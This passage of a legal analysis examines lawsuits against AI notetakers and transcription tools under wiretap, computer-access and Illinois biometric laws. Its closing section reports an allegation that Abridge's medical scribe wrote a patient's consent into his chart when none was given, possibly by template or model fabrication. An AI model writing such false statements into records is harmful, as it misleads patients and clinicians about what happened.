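The BIPA claim might be a better candidate. Otter computes voiceprints in addition to recording, and Illinois law forbids computing one without a written release from the speaker. That would help only where Illinois law applies, and Otter could still argue that this kind of statutory violation isn't a "tortious act" of the sort the exception covers.

Otter's purpose is also in dispute. Otter would say that its bot recorded Brewer's meeting to give a customer a transcript, and that training was a by-product. The plaintiffs would answer that a company can have two purposes at once, especially when it announces one of them in its privacy policy. But Otter may have intended to train its models without intending to commit a tort, for example if it thought that account holders had obtained everyone's permission.

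In March 2026, two federal judges read the crime-tort exception to the wiretap law strictly. In *Nichols v. PeaceHealth*, a patient alleged that a healthcare company's website had sent details such as medical appointments to another company for targeted advertising. A judge in Washington State dismissed the wiretap claim. Inside Class Actions' *Court Dismisses Federal Wiretap Claim Premised on Crime-Tort Exception* (2026) explains that the exception requires an interception made specifically to commit a separate wrong. Two days later, in *Progin v. UMass Memorial Health Care*, a judge in Massachusetts endorsed a "heightened intent requirement", according to Inside Class Actions' *Data Privacy and Cybersecurity*.

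Judges in Lee's district have been more receptive. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that in *Semien v. PubMatic* and *Krzyzek v. OpenX*, two cases against data brokers, Judge Illston let the exception override one party's consent. She also allowed Taylor's suit over the Domino's voice agent to proceed. Her rulings don't bind Lee, but they made it easier for the Otter plaintiffs to present their theory as established.

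O'Connell reports that Lee found the theory plausible, but he doesn't say which wrong she relied on. That matters because in the same order she dismissed both computer-access claims and the invasion-of-privacy claims of all but one plaintiff. It may seem odd that Otter could have intercepted a meeting in order to commit a wrong that the people in the meeting can't sue over.

The two results can be reconciled because the exception depends on what the interceptor was trying to do, while a claim for damages depends on what the plaintiff can show happened. The computer-access claims reportedly failed because the plaintiffs had not alleged the right kind of loss. The CFAA requires that kind of loss for a lawsuit, but a person can commit the underlying crime without causing it. Otter will still have reason to press the point later in the case, because plaintiffs who can't describe a completed wrong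 may struggle to prove that Otter set out to commit one.

The suit's national reach depends largely on the answer. Brewer's first complaint proposed a nationwide class going back to August 2023, but only two of his seven claims, the federal wiretap claim and the CFAA claim, were on its behalf. The others were for people in California. If the CFAA claim can't be revived and the crime-tort argument later fails, guests in states that require only one party's consent would have little basis left to sue. IAPP's *Dressing old laws in class action suits* observes that if the argument succeeds, the difference between federal law and CIPA on consent may not matter in cases like Brewer's. A company that trains on meetings would then need every guest's permission nationwide, unlike a competitor that only returns a transcript to the host.

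### The conversations that nobody described

To sue for invasion of privacy, the plaintiffs had to show they reasonably expected privacy in the meetings Otter recorded. One of them was on a call with a medical provider, and Lee allowed that claim. Others called their conversations "sensitive" without saying what they discussed.

Clifford Chance says the rule concerns "confidential" communications, the term in Section 632, and requires plaintiffs to give some factual detail about the substance. If Lee applied the rule to Section 632 as well as to the privacy torts, it is hard to reconcile with the test in *Flanagan v. Flanagan*, which doesn't depend on the subject of the conversation. Under that test, a conversation about office furniture can be confidential if the people having it reasonably think no one else is listening.

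Details about a meeting's subject may still help show what the participants expected. A patient talking to a doctor probably assumes that no outsider is listening, while forty people on a sales webinar probably assume that somebody is recording. Without any description of a plaintiff's meeting, a judge can't tell which of these it more closely resembled. Brewer's original complaint gives the date and platform of his meeting, but not its subject or the number of people present.

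The fix should be fairly easy for anyone who was in a sensitive meeting. A plaintiff could say that the call was a performance review or a talk with a lawyer without revealing what was said. People whose meetings were routine have less to add, which could divide the class. If each person's expectation of privacy depends on the meeting, a judge might have to examine each meeting separately.

The same plaintiffs still had standing because standing requires only a harm similar to the tort, as in *Lisota*, not every element of the tort.

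### Was the bot inside anyone's computer?

Brewer based the computer-access claims on the theory that Otter gained access to every participant's laptop or phone by joining a meeting. Brewer said that Otter obtained data from those devices without authorisation and with intent to defraud.

O'Connell reports that Lee dismissed the claims for lack of a "cognizable loss", meaning one that the law recognises. The CFAA provision that Brewer chose requires a private plaintiff to have at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The Act defines loss mainly as costs such as investigating an intrusion, repairing a system or losing revenue during an interruption. Brewer counted his lost privacy and lost control over his data, which are not costs of that kind.

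For the CDAFA claim, he argued instead that Otter had profited from the participants' data and that they were entitled to a share. This fits the facts better, because the data Otter allegedly took was useful to Otter but its taking caused the speakers no expense they could itemize. But the argument doesn't identify a loss to the speakers. Three months earlier, a California federal judge reached a similar combination of results in a case about smart televisions. Law360's *Smart TV Viewer Data Class Action Narrowed, But Privacy Claims Proceed* (2026) reports that viewers had standing to sue over the sale of their viewing histories but failed to state a CDAFA claim.

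Even if their loss were recognised, the plaintiffs would have to explain how Otter accessed their devices. Mealey's describes the defect in their claim as a failure to plead unauthorised access. A participant's computer sends sound to the meeting platform, where the bot receives it as every other participant does. If receiving that sound counted as access to the speaker's computer, everyone listening on a Zoom call would be accessing it too.

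### After the August order

In *AI changes the conversation around California’s wiretap law*, Dinzeo (2026) treats the order as a clue to how judges might handle similar claims over ChatGPT and Grok, but stresses that the Otter case is at an early stage. As of early December 2026, there was no report of an amended complaint or another ruling in the case.

Brewer's lack of an Otter account matters because Otter might argue that its account holders agreed to its use of their data when they signed up. That defence worked for Meta in September. A Messenger user had sued Meta under an anti-hacking law over the alleged collection of his voiceprint, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026). A federal judge in California dismissed the suit because the user had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he signed up, as Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action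 Over 'Voiceprints'* reports. Brewer's proposed classes exclude account holders and hosts who authorised the bot.

Otter will probably argue next that the guests knew about the bot, which would depend on the details of each meeting. Some account holders will have turned on the advance email. Some hosts will have announced the bot and waited for objections, and regular participants in a weekly meeting may have received Otter's notes for months. Guests in these meetings may have consented, at least to the recording. The plaintiffs can answer that none of this told anyone about training, a complaint the whole class would share. That answer supports a claim about the use of conversations better than one about recording them.

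Hosts who use the bot also face some legal risk. O'Connell warns wealth management firms that a client could sue them directly over an undisclosed recording and seek the same statutory damages. Under CIPA, a host could be accused of aiding Otter or of recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. The federal risk looks smaller, because the judge in *Nichols* held that nobody is liable under the Act merely for procuring another company's interception. In California, a host who relied on Otter's default settings would be in a difficult position, because Otter's terms had made the account holder responsible for getting the guests' permission.

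## Granola's notetaker: recording with no visible bot

Granola, a notetaking app that launched in May 2024, adds no participant to the meeting, unlike Otter, whose bot appears in the participant list. On 30 July 2026 Tarra Chamberlain, who lives in Florida, sued the companies behind Granola in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. She alleges that another participant's copy of the app captured what she said on Microsoft Teams or Zoom without her knowledge. Saladrigas and colleagues point out that she had never used the app or agreed to its terms.

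The defendants in *Chamberlain v. Granola* are Granola, Inc., a Delaware company with an office in San Francisco, and its British affiliate, Granola Labs Ltd. Chamberlain brings seven claims, including claims under the federal Wiretap Act and Sections 631 and 632 of CIPA, for a proposed nationwide class and a California subclass. On 12 August the law firm Barnes & Thornburg predicted that if even Otter's visible bot was ruled an unlawful eavesdropper, it would be "a very bad sign for Granola". The next day Judge Lee let the main claims against Otter proceed. She found only that the claims were plausible, and her order doesn't bind Edward Chen, the judge in Granola's case.

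### Sound from the user's own computer

PPC Land's *Granola sued for recording meetings without consent to train AI models* describes a complaint alleging that the app captures the user's voice through the microphone and everyone else's from the computer's audio output. This works with almost any calling program, and Granola can also capture in-person conversations. The audio goes straight to an outside transcription company, which transcribes it while people are still talking.

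Granola's *More than just an AI meeting assistant* advertises that the app "captures your meeting audio locally", but the transcription isn't local. BuildBetter's *Is Granola Private?* (2026), a review by a company that sells a competing recorder, names Deepgram and AssemblyAI as the transcription providers. It also reports that in 2025 an exposed AssemblyAI access key left transcripts from 333 people testing Granola's iPhone app open to outsiders, although Granola says nobody exploited the mistake.

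### Where the interception happens

Section 631 covers communications in transit, and Granola can argue that its app copied Chamberlain's words only after the meeting platform had delivered them to the other person's computer. The app captured the sound on its way to the speakers, which is much like holding a tape recorder up to a loudspeaker.

Chamberlain has two good answers. First, under the federal timing test, an app that transcribes live captures speech almost as soon as it is transmitted. Second, the California wording also covers a communication as it arrives, so capture at the listener's end can still count. But that wording refers to arrival at a place in California, which may be a problem for a plaintiff from Florida.

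Chamberlain could instead point to the moment when the audio leaves the user's computer for the transcription company. This argument is less convincing because Granola's software creates that transmission, which isn't the message she sent.

Section 632's ban on eavesdropping and recording avoids the problem because it applies whether or not the words are in transit. Granola will probably answer that it doesn't record. In *Why Granola doesn't use a bot*, posted before the suit, Granola's founders, Pedregal and Stephenson, write that the app processes audio but doesn't "record or retain it", because they wanted it to feel like "a notepad, not a recorder".

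The company's own wording may undermine that distinction. An earlier version of Granola's *Privacy Policy* called the captured audio "recordings" and promised to delete them after transcription. Deletion leaves less to steal, but it doesn't undo the capture, and a nearly word-for-word transcript preserves most of what a speaker would want kept private. Even if a transcript isn't a recording, Chamberlain can argue that Granola eavesdropped.

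### A notepad or a tape recorder?

If a recruiter in San Diego interviews a candidate in Miami by video and takes notes by hand, the candidate has no claim under either section. Section 632 requires a device, and Section 631 doesn't cover the recruiter, who is a party to the conversation.

If the recruiter secretly records and transcribes the conversation with a program that runs on the laptop and sends nothing out, the software company never receives it. BuildBetter sells a program that can work this way. The recruiter is a party to the conversation, as in *Rogers v. Ulrich*, but the candidate could still sue the recruiter for secret recording under Section 632.

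The recruiter starts the app and chooses which meeting to capture, so Granola can argue that the recruiter does the recording. But the software sends the audio to an outside transcription company that Granola selected and that, according to the complaint, acts as Granola's agent. Both of them could therefore be responsible. Whether Granola is an outsider under Section 631 depends on the extension and capability tests, and the recruiter's choice to start the app doesn't settle it.

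Granola's founders call it "a notepad that writes itself". The comparison fits the summary better than the transcript, since a person taking notes leaves out most of the conversation. Chris Pedregal, Granola's chief executive, said in Platformer's *This AI notetaker won't sell surveillance to your boss* that the company first planned to delete transcripts after producing the notes. It kept them because users might want to regenerate their notes, and it is now considering deleting transcripts automatically after some period. Deletion would make Granola more like a notepad, though an outside company would still have processed every word.

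Chamberlain also objects that users can create a public link to a transcript, which lets anyone who has it ask a chatbot what people said in the meeting. This is a reasonable privacy complaint, but it adds little to the Section 631 claim, because in *Rogers* playing the tape to other people didn't turn the recording into wiretapping.

### "Won't know it's there"

Chamberlain quotes Granola's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, Granola also argued on the site that visible bots change how people behave on calls. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI Meeting Tools Face Wiretapping Wake-Up Call* (2026) reports that she contrasts Granola with tools that join visibly, announce themselves or let participants remove them.

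The line helps her most on consent. Otter can argue that guests who saw its bot and kept talking had agreed to be recorded, but Granola can't make that argument unless the user told the guests or turned on a notice. The lack of notice also helps her show that her meeting was confidential under Section 632, because people who see no sign of a recorder have more reason to think nobody is recording.

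Pedregal told Platformer that hiding the app "wasn't the original goal". He and his co-founder wanted a tool that would work in any meeting, including one in person, and using the computer's own audio was the only way to do that. They also disliked bots, and in their post they describe a bot as "a creepy third party lurking in the corner of every call". Many people would agree, but someone worried about secret listening may prefer a bot they can see.

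Even if Pedregal's account is true, it may do little to show that Granola lacked intent. Judge Illston's test in the ConverseNow case was whether the company had captured the call deliberately, and Granola plainly intends to capture meetings. A benign motive might matter more to the claim for intrusion upon seclusion, where Chamberlain must show that the intrusion was highly offensive.

### Notices that the user must switch on

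Granola offers two notices, a message in the meeting chat and a watermark on the user's video. Neither is on by default. To use the chat message in Google Meet, a user must install a browser extension, according to Granola's *For individuals*. The watermark requires the user to install a virtual camera and select it in the meeting app.

The sample chat message on Granola's help page names the company and tells people that the user is transcribing. That is more than Thompson heard when she called Chipotle, though the message doesn't mention training. Granola posts it slightly late, after transcription has started and another participant has joined. Someone who dials in by phone would see neither notice.

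Granola's founders write that the app reminds users to ask permission every time they start taking notes. The company tells customers that they "remain responsible for determining what notice or consent is required". This arrangement is similar to Otter's and has the same weakness.

Pedregal told Platformer that Granola would ask everyone in a meeting for consent if Zoom and Google Meet offered outside developers a way to do it, but that the platforms are promoting their own notetakers. Google's *Require explicit consent for take notes with Gemini recordings and transcripts* (2026) gives this claim some support, as it announced a setting that makes participants agree before Meet's own notetaker starts. Google left the setting off by default and paused its release in June 2026, so guests in Google's meetings may not be asked for consent either.

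But Granola already had a way to ask guests for consent in some meetings. Google Workspace Marketplace's *Granola for Google Calendar* (2025) describes an add-on that sends guests to a consent page, where they must click "Join now" before entering the meeting. The user has to install the add-on, and it wouldn't help with unscheduled calls or in-person conversations. Still, the add-on makes it harder for Granola to argue that it had no practical way to get guests' consent.

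Pedregal also predicted that people in work meetings will eventually expect transcription by default and will have to ask not to be transcribed. That would weaken claims under Section 632, because expecting not to be recorded becomes less reasonable as more people use hidden notetakers. Granola could argue that this has already happened in offices, but that would be awkward because its founders wrote in their post that what is acceptable in a meeting "is still being worked out".

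### Training on the words of people without accounts

Granola's *Model training* explains that the company may use anonymised data to improve its service unless the user opts out. Enterprise customers are opted out by default. On the Free and Business plans the setting is on by default, and each Business user has to turn it off individually. A supplier meeting with employees of a company on the Business plan therefore relies on whoever is running Granola to have turned it off.

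Granola's app has a setting called "Use my data to improve models for everyone", but much of that data is what other people said, and they have no setting to change. Users can opt out, though only from future training. Chamberlain argues that guests without accounts can't make even that limited choice.

Granola's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since 8 September, says people without an account can contact the company about their data preferences. The offer appears in a passage on marketing messages, and a guest who doesn't know about the app has no reason to read it. Even if a guest does write in, the policy says Granola won't remove de-identified data from models it has already trained, because that might require retraining them from scratch. Granola may also struggle to find one guest's words if it has removed the names properly.

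In the same policy, Granola says it trains on users' data "when you are opted in", but users are opted in by default.

Chamberlain can use these documents to argue that Granola is an outsider with its own use for the conversation. They are enough to show capability, but under the extension test she would need to plausibly allege that Granola actually trained on guests' conversations.

### A plaintiff who never used the product

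Saladrigas and colleagues call the proposed class "novel" because its members never used Granola. That seems overstated, because wiretap law has always protected people who had nothing to do with the listening device. Brewer had no Otter account, and the callers suing Google and ConverseNow weren't those companies' customers either.

Chamberlain, like Brewer, has no account, which helps the argument that there was no consent. But a guest may struggle to prove that a hidden app was running. Chamberlain needs facts about particular meetings, and the first Gemini complaint failed partly because it lacked such facts.

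Finding the rest of the class could be difficult too. Chamberlain estimates that it includes millions of people. Granola knows who its users are, but it labels some speakers only generically and doesn't keep recordings of their voices. Calendar entries could identify the people invited to scheduled meetings. The transcripts might also provide evidence about consent, because they should include any announcement a user made about the app after starting it.

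### When a Floridian can use a California law

CIPA's stated aim is to protect "the people of this state", but its damages section lets any person injured by a violation sue. California courts presume that a state statute doesn't govern conduct outside California unless the Legislature made clear that it does. Together, these points suggest that where the interception happened matters more than where the plaintiff lives.

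The leading decision is *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), in which plaintiffs in California sued over calls that a brokerage's Atlanta office had secretly recorded. Georgia required only one party's consent. The Supreme Court of California asked which state's interests would suffer more if the other's law applied, and it chose California's rule, which requires everyone on the call to consent. But it refused damages for past calls because the firm might reasonably have relied on Georgia law.

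Chamberlain is in the opposite position, since she lives outside California and is suing a company with an office there. Her case is closer to *Valentine v. NebuAd* (2011), in which a federal judge in the same district allowed people from other states to sue a California company under CIPA for allegedly monitoring their web browsing.

Much therefore depends on where the Granola user was. If that person was in San Diego, Chamberlain's words reached California and the app captured them there, so her home in Florida shouldn't matter much. The user's presence there would also help answer the argument that the app acted after her words had arrived, because Section 631 covers communications as people in California receive them.

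If the user was in Texas, she would need another link to California. The complaint describes Granola's San Francisco office as the hub of its North American "go-to-market" work, and mentions local customers, events and billboards. These facts may help persuade the court that it has jurisdiction over Granola, including the British affiliate. They are weaker evidence that an interception took place in California, because Granola could sell its app there and still capture the conversation elsewhere. Evidence that staff or servers in California handled the audio would be more useful.

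Florida also requires everyone's consent, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls*, so applying California's rule to Chamberlain would not override a Florida decision to allow secret recording. It could override such a decision for class members in the many states that require only one party's consent. Granola could argue, as the brokerage did in *Kearney*, that people there were entitled to follow their own state's law.

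The federal claim would avoid this problem, but the Granola user's consent defeats it unless the crime-tort exception applies. Barnes & Thornburg warns that if the federal claim fails, Chamberlain, who lives in Florida, will have only California statutes to rely on and will find it much harder to represent a nationwide class. The California subclass may also need another representative. A class representative normally has to belong to the class, and Chamberlain doesn't if the subclass includes only California residents. Her lawyers could try to fix that by adding a plaintiff from California.

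### Granola's response

Granola had made no public statement about the suit by 18 October 2026, according to BuildBetter. Its fullest defence of the design is still the founders' post from before the suit. Granola's *Is there an AI that takes notes for you* also says that the other people in a conversation "should know" about the app, which is hard to reconcile with the line Chamberlain quotes.

The product doesn't appear to have changed much. Granola's help page still described both notices as optional in late November, though administrators on the Enterprise plan can require them. BuildBetter found that the pricing page listed an organisation-wide notification as a pilot. The new privacy policy probably wasn't a response to the suit, although it took effect 40 days afterwards, because Chamberlain had already cited a version dated 24 July with a similar warning about removing data from models.

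Granola's deadline to respond in court moved to 12 October. BuildBetter found later filings on the docket but couldn't confirm whether they included an answer or a motion to dismiss. As of early December 2026, no ruling had been reported.

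## Voiceprints: the Illinois suits against Fireflies and Zoom

To show who said what in a meeting transcript, a notetaker may analyse how each person's voice sounds, and that can bring it under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). Since 2008 the Act has regulated how private companies collect voiceprints, fingerprints and scans of faces, hands and eyes. People in Illinois have used it to sue Fireflies, Microsoft and Zoom over meeting transcripts, and similar claims against Otter survived a motion to dismiss in August 2026.

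### How software works out who is speaking

Meeting software can separate the speakers in a recording by their voices, a process engineers call diarization. If three people hold a video meeting and two of them share a laptop, the software cuts the audio into short stretches and turns each one into a list of numbers that describes the voice. It then groups stretches with similar numbers and labels the groups "Speaker 1", "Speaker 2" and "Speaker 3". At this stage, the software has not identified any of the speakers.

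A user may type in the names, or the meeting platform may supply them from the display name that each connection usually has, though that won't separate two people on one laptop. The software may also find a name by comparing the numbers with patterns it stored after earlier meetings. AI CERTs, a company that certifies people in AI skills, notes that such numbers can persist and let software recognise a speaker later.

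The Act lists voiceprints among the "biometric identifiers" it protects but doesn't define the word, as MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* points out. A pattern that software stores under someone's name and checks against new recordings is a voiceprint on almost any definition. It is less clear whether the grouping step creates one. Plaintiffs say that numbers good enough to separate two voices are already voiceprints. A vendor that deletes the numbers after each meeting can reply that it never identified anyone, and a vendor that takes its speaker labels from the meeting platform may not analyse voices at all.

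### What the Act requires

A company that holds voiceprints must publish a policy on how long it keeps them. It must destroy them once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Before collecting a voiceprint, the company must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and how long it will keep the data. It must also get a written release. An electronic signature is enough, so a guest could sign on screen before joining a meeting. The law firm Epstein Becker Green explains that the concern behind such rules is that people can change a stolen password but not their voice.

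A person can recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arises every time a company collects someone's data without a release, which could greatly multiply these sums. The legislature responded in August 2024 by limiting a person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from them by the same method.

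Take ten volunteers in Illinois who meet online 50 times a year, with a notetaker that computes a voiceprint of each of them at every meeting:

| | Negligent | Reckless or intentional |
|---|---|---|
| One recovery per collection (500) | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
| One recovery per person (10) | $10,000 | $50,000 |

The amendment stops total damages from growing with the number of meetings, but they still grow with the number of people. A vendor that collected voiceprints from 20,000 people in Illinois could owe $20 million even if it was only negligent. Plaintiffs usually ask for separate damages over the missing retention policy, which would double the total if a court awarded both.

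In February, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard argument on whether the amendment also limits damages in suits that were already pending when it passed (Smith, Gambrell & Russell, 2026). That dispute matters less to the Fireflies, Microsoft and Zoom suits, which all came after the amendment.

### A nonprofit's meeting

On 18 November 2025 Katelin Cruz, who lives in Illinois, joined an online meeting hosted by Western Illinois Dreamers, a nonprofit. Another participant turned on Fireflies, an AI notetaker, through the nonprofit's account. Cruz had no Fireflies account and had never agreed to its terms. She sued a month later in federal court in Illinois, and her *Class Action Complaint* proposes a class of everyone whose voice data Fireflies collected in Illinois over the previous five years, except people who had accepted its terms beforehand.

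Cruz alleges that Fireflies analysed her voice, identified her as a distinct speaker and attributed statements to her in the transcript. She says the company gave her no written notice about biometric data, didn't ask her for a release and has never published the required retention policy. Fireflies' privacy policy says only that it deletes personal information when it is "no longer needed" or when a user asks.

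Cruz's evidence that Fireflies makes voiceprints is weaker. It is mainly a line on the company's website saying that its Speaker Recognition feature "identifies different speakers in meetings and audio files". Cruz argues in the complaint that this "necessarily" requires a template of each voice. That doesn't follow for live meetings, because Fireflies might take the names from Zoom or Teams. The reference to "audio files" helps her more, because an uploaded recording usually comes without a list of who was speaking when, so software that separates the speakers has to rely on their voices. She would still need to show that Fireflies used the same method in her meeting, and that grouping voices is enough to count as making voiceprints.

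Cruz also points out that Fireflies' privacy policy covers Californian and European privacy law but never mentions BIPA or voiceprints. She takes this as a sign that the company knew about privacy rules and neglected BIPA, which could support the higher damages. But Fireflies may equally have omitted BIPA because it believed it didn't collect voiceprints.

Fireflies had not started to defend the case when Fisher Phillips' *AI Meeting Tools Are the Latest Target of Illinois BIPA Class Actions* appeared in January 2026, and no defence had been reported by early December. Fireflies, a Delaware company based in California, is likely to object that an Illinois court lacks jurisdiction over it. Cruz's lawyers prepared for that objection by alleging that Fireflies sold a subscription to an Illinois organisation and advertised jobs in the state.

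In March 2026 the same lawyers sued Fireflies again, on behalf of Ethan Fricker, who says it collected his voiceprint in meetings he attended while working for Power Kiosk, according to Top Class Actions (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of BIPA Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) lists two further suits against Fireflies, *Martinez* in Illinois and *Parrinello* in California. By early December, no decision had been reported on whether any of these suits can go ahead.

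### Must the data be able to identify the speaker?

The most informative ruling so far comes from a suit against Meta. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois user of Facebook and Messenger, dictated texts, sent voice recordings and made audio calls. She sued in 2023, alleging that Meta had collected her voiceprint. Meta later asked for summary judgment, arguing that it held "mere voice recordings" and had never used them to identify her.

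Judge Susan Illston, who also ruled in the ConverseNow case, refused in May 2026. She unsealed the decision in June, according to MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026). She held that it doesn't matter whether Meta actually identified Delgado, because "BIPA applies if it could." According to Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, Delgado had produced evidence that Meta could link recordings to users through their accounts and through systems that estimate whether data belongs to the same person. Illston also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint exists only if the user has enrolled by submitting a voice sample under their own name.

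The ruling came after both sides had gathered evidence, unlike most decisions in the notetaker and voice-agent cases. But Illston decided only that the evidence about Meta's abilities was disputed, so Meta may still win at trial. In July she refused to let Meta appeal immediately, saying the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above her, had already supplied the legal standard, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026).

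That standard comes from *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), in which a man who didn't use Facebook sued because it had computed "face signatures" from photos his friends uploaded. He lost because the signatures couldn't identify anyone, according to Illston's summary in *Order Re: Discovery Dispute* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

A notetaker company could use *Zellmer* to argue that the numbers it computes from a guest's voice are like the face signatures in that case, since it has no account or earlier recording to match them with. The argument is strongest when the transcript labels the guest "Speaker 2". It is weaker when the transcript includes the guest's name, because the company then has both the voice pattern and the person's identity.

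The trial judge in *Zellmer* ruled for Meta partly because it couldn't practically get consent from everyone in its users' photos. The Ninth Circuit also rejected that reasoning, according to Mintz's *String Of Numbers Or Identifier*. A notetaker company would therefore struggle to argue that the Act can't apply to guests because they are hard to reach. Its argument would be weaker than Meta's, since the guests are in the meeting.

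The reach of Illston's own ruling is less clear. Meta objected earlier in the case that Delgado was asking whether it had technology that could turn a recording into something else that identifies people. This is a fair point, because anyone with the right software can make a voiceprint from a clear recording. If that possibility were enough, every voicemail would be a voiceprint. The Act excludes photographs but protects scans of face geometry, which suggests that it distinguishes raw material from measurements taken from it. Delgado could answer that the Act's exclusions don't mention sound recordings. Illston declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint, so companies know that capability matters but not how much processing creates a voiceprint.

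Courts in Illinois don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit, but some have been at least as favourable to plaintiffs. The capability rule came from a federal judge in Illinois. The same judge held in *Lewis v. Maverick Transportation* that plaintiffs needn't allege that a company used their data to identify them, as Troutman reports. Plaintiffs in a state-court case over Apple's assistant Siri argue that ordinary speech recognition produces numbers that could identify a speaker. The judge found the theory plausible and approved a class, according to Mondaq's *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class*. If that theory succeeds, a vendor could violate the Act just by transcribing speech, even if it never labelled the speakers.

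### Zoom and Teams

Ken Sheldon and Shanaya Grant sued Zoom in federal court in California on 25 September 2026 over AI Companion, its transcription and summary tool. *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent* (Richards, 2026) describes a test their team ran, meant to show what the technology can do. The team recorded a meeting with AI Companion running, then gave the audio to Scribe, a Zoom product for software developers, along with short, unlabelled voice samples recorded separately. Scribe allegedly matched each sample to the same person's speech throughout the meeting from the voice alone.

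This is much better evidence than a line of advertising. Software can group the voices in one recording just by telling them apart, but matching a separate sample shows that it can find a particular person again. If the meeting transcript names that person, the match also reveals whose voice is in the sample. That looks like the capability Illston described. Her ruling doesn't bind the judge in Zoom's case, but it should carry some weight because it comes from the same federal district.

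The test used Scribe, so its result applies to Zoom's AI features only if the two run on the same technology, as Zoom has reportedly said. The plaintiffs supplied the samples, and the result doesn't show that Zoom keeps a profile of anyone after a meeting. They also cite a Zoom patent from February 2025 that describes storing voiceprints alongside user accounts. Companies often patent methods they never use, so the patent is stronger evidence that Zoom had considered the idea than that it had adopted it.

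Zoom allegedly left consent to meeting hosts, although it had warned investors in its annual reports that failing to get consent under BIPA could lead to class actions. Guests who joined without accounts reportedly saw only a pop-up saying "AI Companion has been turned on."

Sheldon and Grant also bring a claim that Cruz didn't, for sharing biometric data without consent. They say ZoomMate, an add-on launched in June 2026, sends speaker data to companies such as Salesforce and OpenAI. This claim needs more detail than the others because sending another company a transcript with speakers' names isn't obviously sharing a voiceprint, since the transcript contains no measurements of anyone's voice.

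*Basich v. Microsoft* is in federal court in Washington State. Five Illinois residents allege that live transcription in Teams collected their voice data without written consent, according to WNBF's *AI Meeting Notes Can Show Up As Evidence In Lawsuits*. AI CERTs describes the proposed class as every Illinois resident who has appeared in a transcribed Teams meeting since 2021. Microsoft and Zoom run their own meeting platforms, so they know which connection each voice comes from. They can therefore argue that they label most speakers without a voiceprint, but the same information makes it easier to attach a name to a voiceprint if they do compute one. As of early December 2026, neither case had a reported ruling.

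### How the claim differs from wiretapping

Cruz concedes in her complaint that Fireflies can tell participants it is present. That concession could badly damage her claim in a California wiretap case, as it could for guests who saw Otter's bot, but it helps Fireflies very little under BIPA. A recording notice doesn't mention voiceprints, why the company wants them or a date for deleting them. Even if it did, Fireflies would still need a written release, which a guest doesn't sign by staying on the call.

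General terms of service may not be enough either. Meta used its sign-up terms to defeat a Messenger user's voiceprint suit under California law in September 2026, but the BIPA case against the company continues, according to Kimery (2026) in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*.

Under BIPA, plaintiffs also don't have to prove several of the points that take up most of a wiretap case. Cruz doesn't have to show that the meeting was confidential, that Fireflies captured her words in transit or that it was an outsider to the conversation. She doesn't have to prove a deliberate interception either, since negligence is enough for damages of $1,000. The nonprofit's consent is not a defence, because the release must come from the speaker or someone legally authorised to act for them.

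Cruz alleges that Fireflies never obtains a written release for biometric data from anyone in a meeting. If that is true, the answer on consent is the same for the whole class. This could make a class easier to approve than in the Otter case, where consent may differ from meeting to meeting.

But BIPA plaintiffs, unlike wiretap plaintiffs, must prove that the software made a voiceprint. They also need a connection to Illinois, so the Act probably wouldn't help Chamberlain, the Florida woman suing Granola. Unless courts accept the theory in the Siri case, a vendor could avoid much of the risk under BIPA by taking speakers' names from the meeting platform instead of analysing their voices. This wouldn't protect it from a wiretap claim, because it would still receive and transcribe the conversation.

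## AI notes in the doctor's office: Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare

Unlike most of the plaintiffs so far, Jose Saucedo sued the health system that used the software rather than the company that made it. In July 2025 he had a routine physical exam at a clinic run by Sharp HealthCare in the San Diego area. He later read in the visit notes on the patient portal that he had been "advised" of an audio recording and had "consented" to it. He says nobody told him or asked him. On 26 November 2025 he filed a proposed class action, *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, in San Diego Superior Court.

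### What an ambient scribe does

Sharp's doctors were using an ambient scribe, a tool that listens to a medical visit and drafts the doctor's note. Its maker, Abridge, is a Pittsburgh company. The doctor starts an app on a phone, which Abridge recommends placing "in between you and your patient without any obstructions". The app sends the audio to Abridge's servers, where software transcribes the conversation and turns it into a draft. Doctors have to review and correct the draft before it enters the patient's record, as Sisson explains in *Does AI belong in the exam room?*

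More than 200 large health systems have deployed Abridge, according to Medscape Medical News' *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent*. The American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) cites a study of Abridge and two rival products at five academic medical centres, in which documentation time fell by 16 minutes and each clinician saw 0.49 more patients a week. In another study, of 263 clinicians, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, according to *Ambient AI Lawsuit Highlights Importance of Patient Consent*, a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review. None of these figures measures the accuracy of the notes.

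### How a false consent could get into a note

Abridge (2025) announced its deal with Sharp in April 2025 with a saying from one of Sharp's doctors: "If you didn't write it down, it didn't happen." Saucedo alleges that his chart records a consent he never gave.

His lawyers call the sentence "boilerplate language". De Marco (2025) reports in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* that the complaint alleges Abridge inserted such statements automatically. If so, the sentence may come from a template that goes into every draft, whether or not the doctor asked for consent. A language model could also have made the sentence up while drafting the note, but identical wording in many charts would point to a template. Fisher Phillips' *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* advises businesses to switch off any such default and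 make staff confirm consent by hand.

The doctor could have deleted the sentence when reviewing the draft. But a doctor checking a note is probably looking for medical mistakes, such as a wrong dose, and could easily skip a line that looks the same in every chart.

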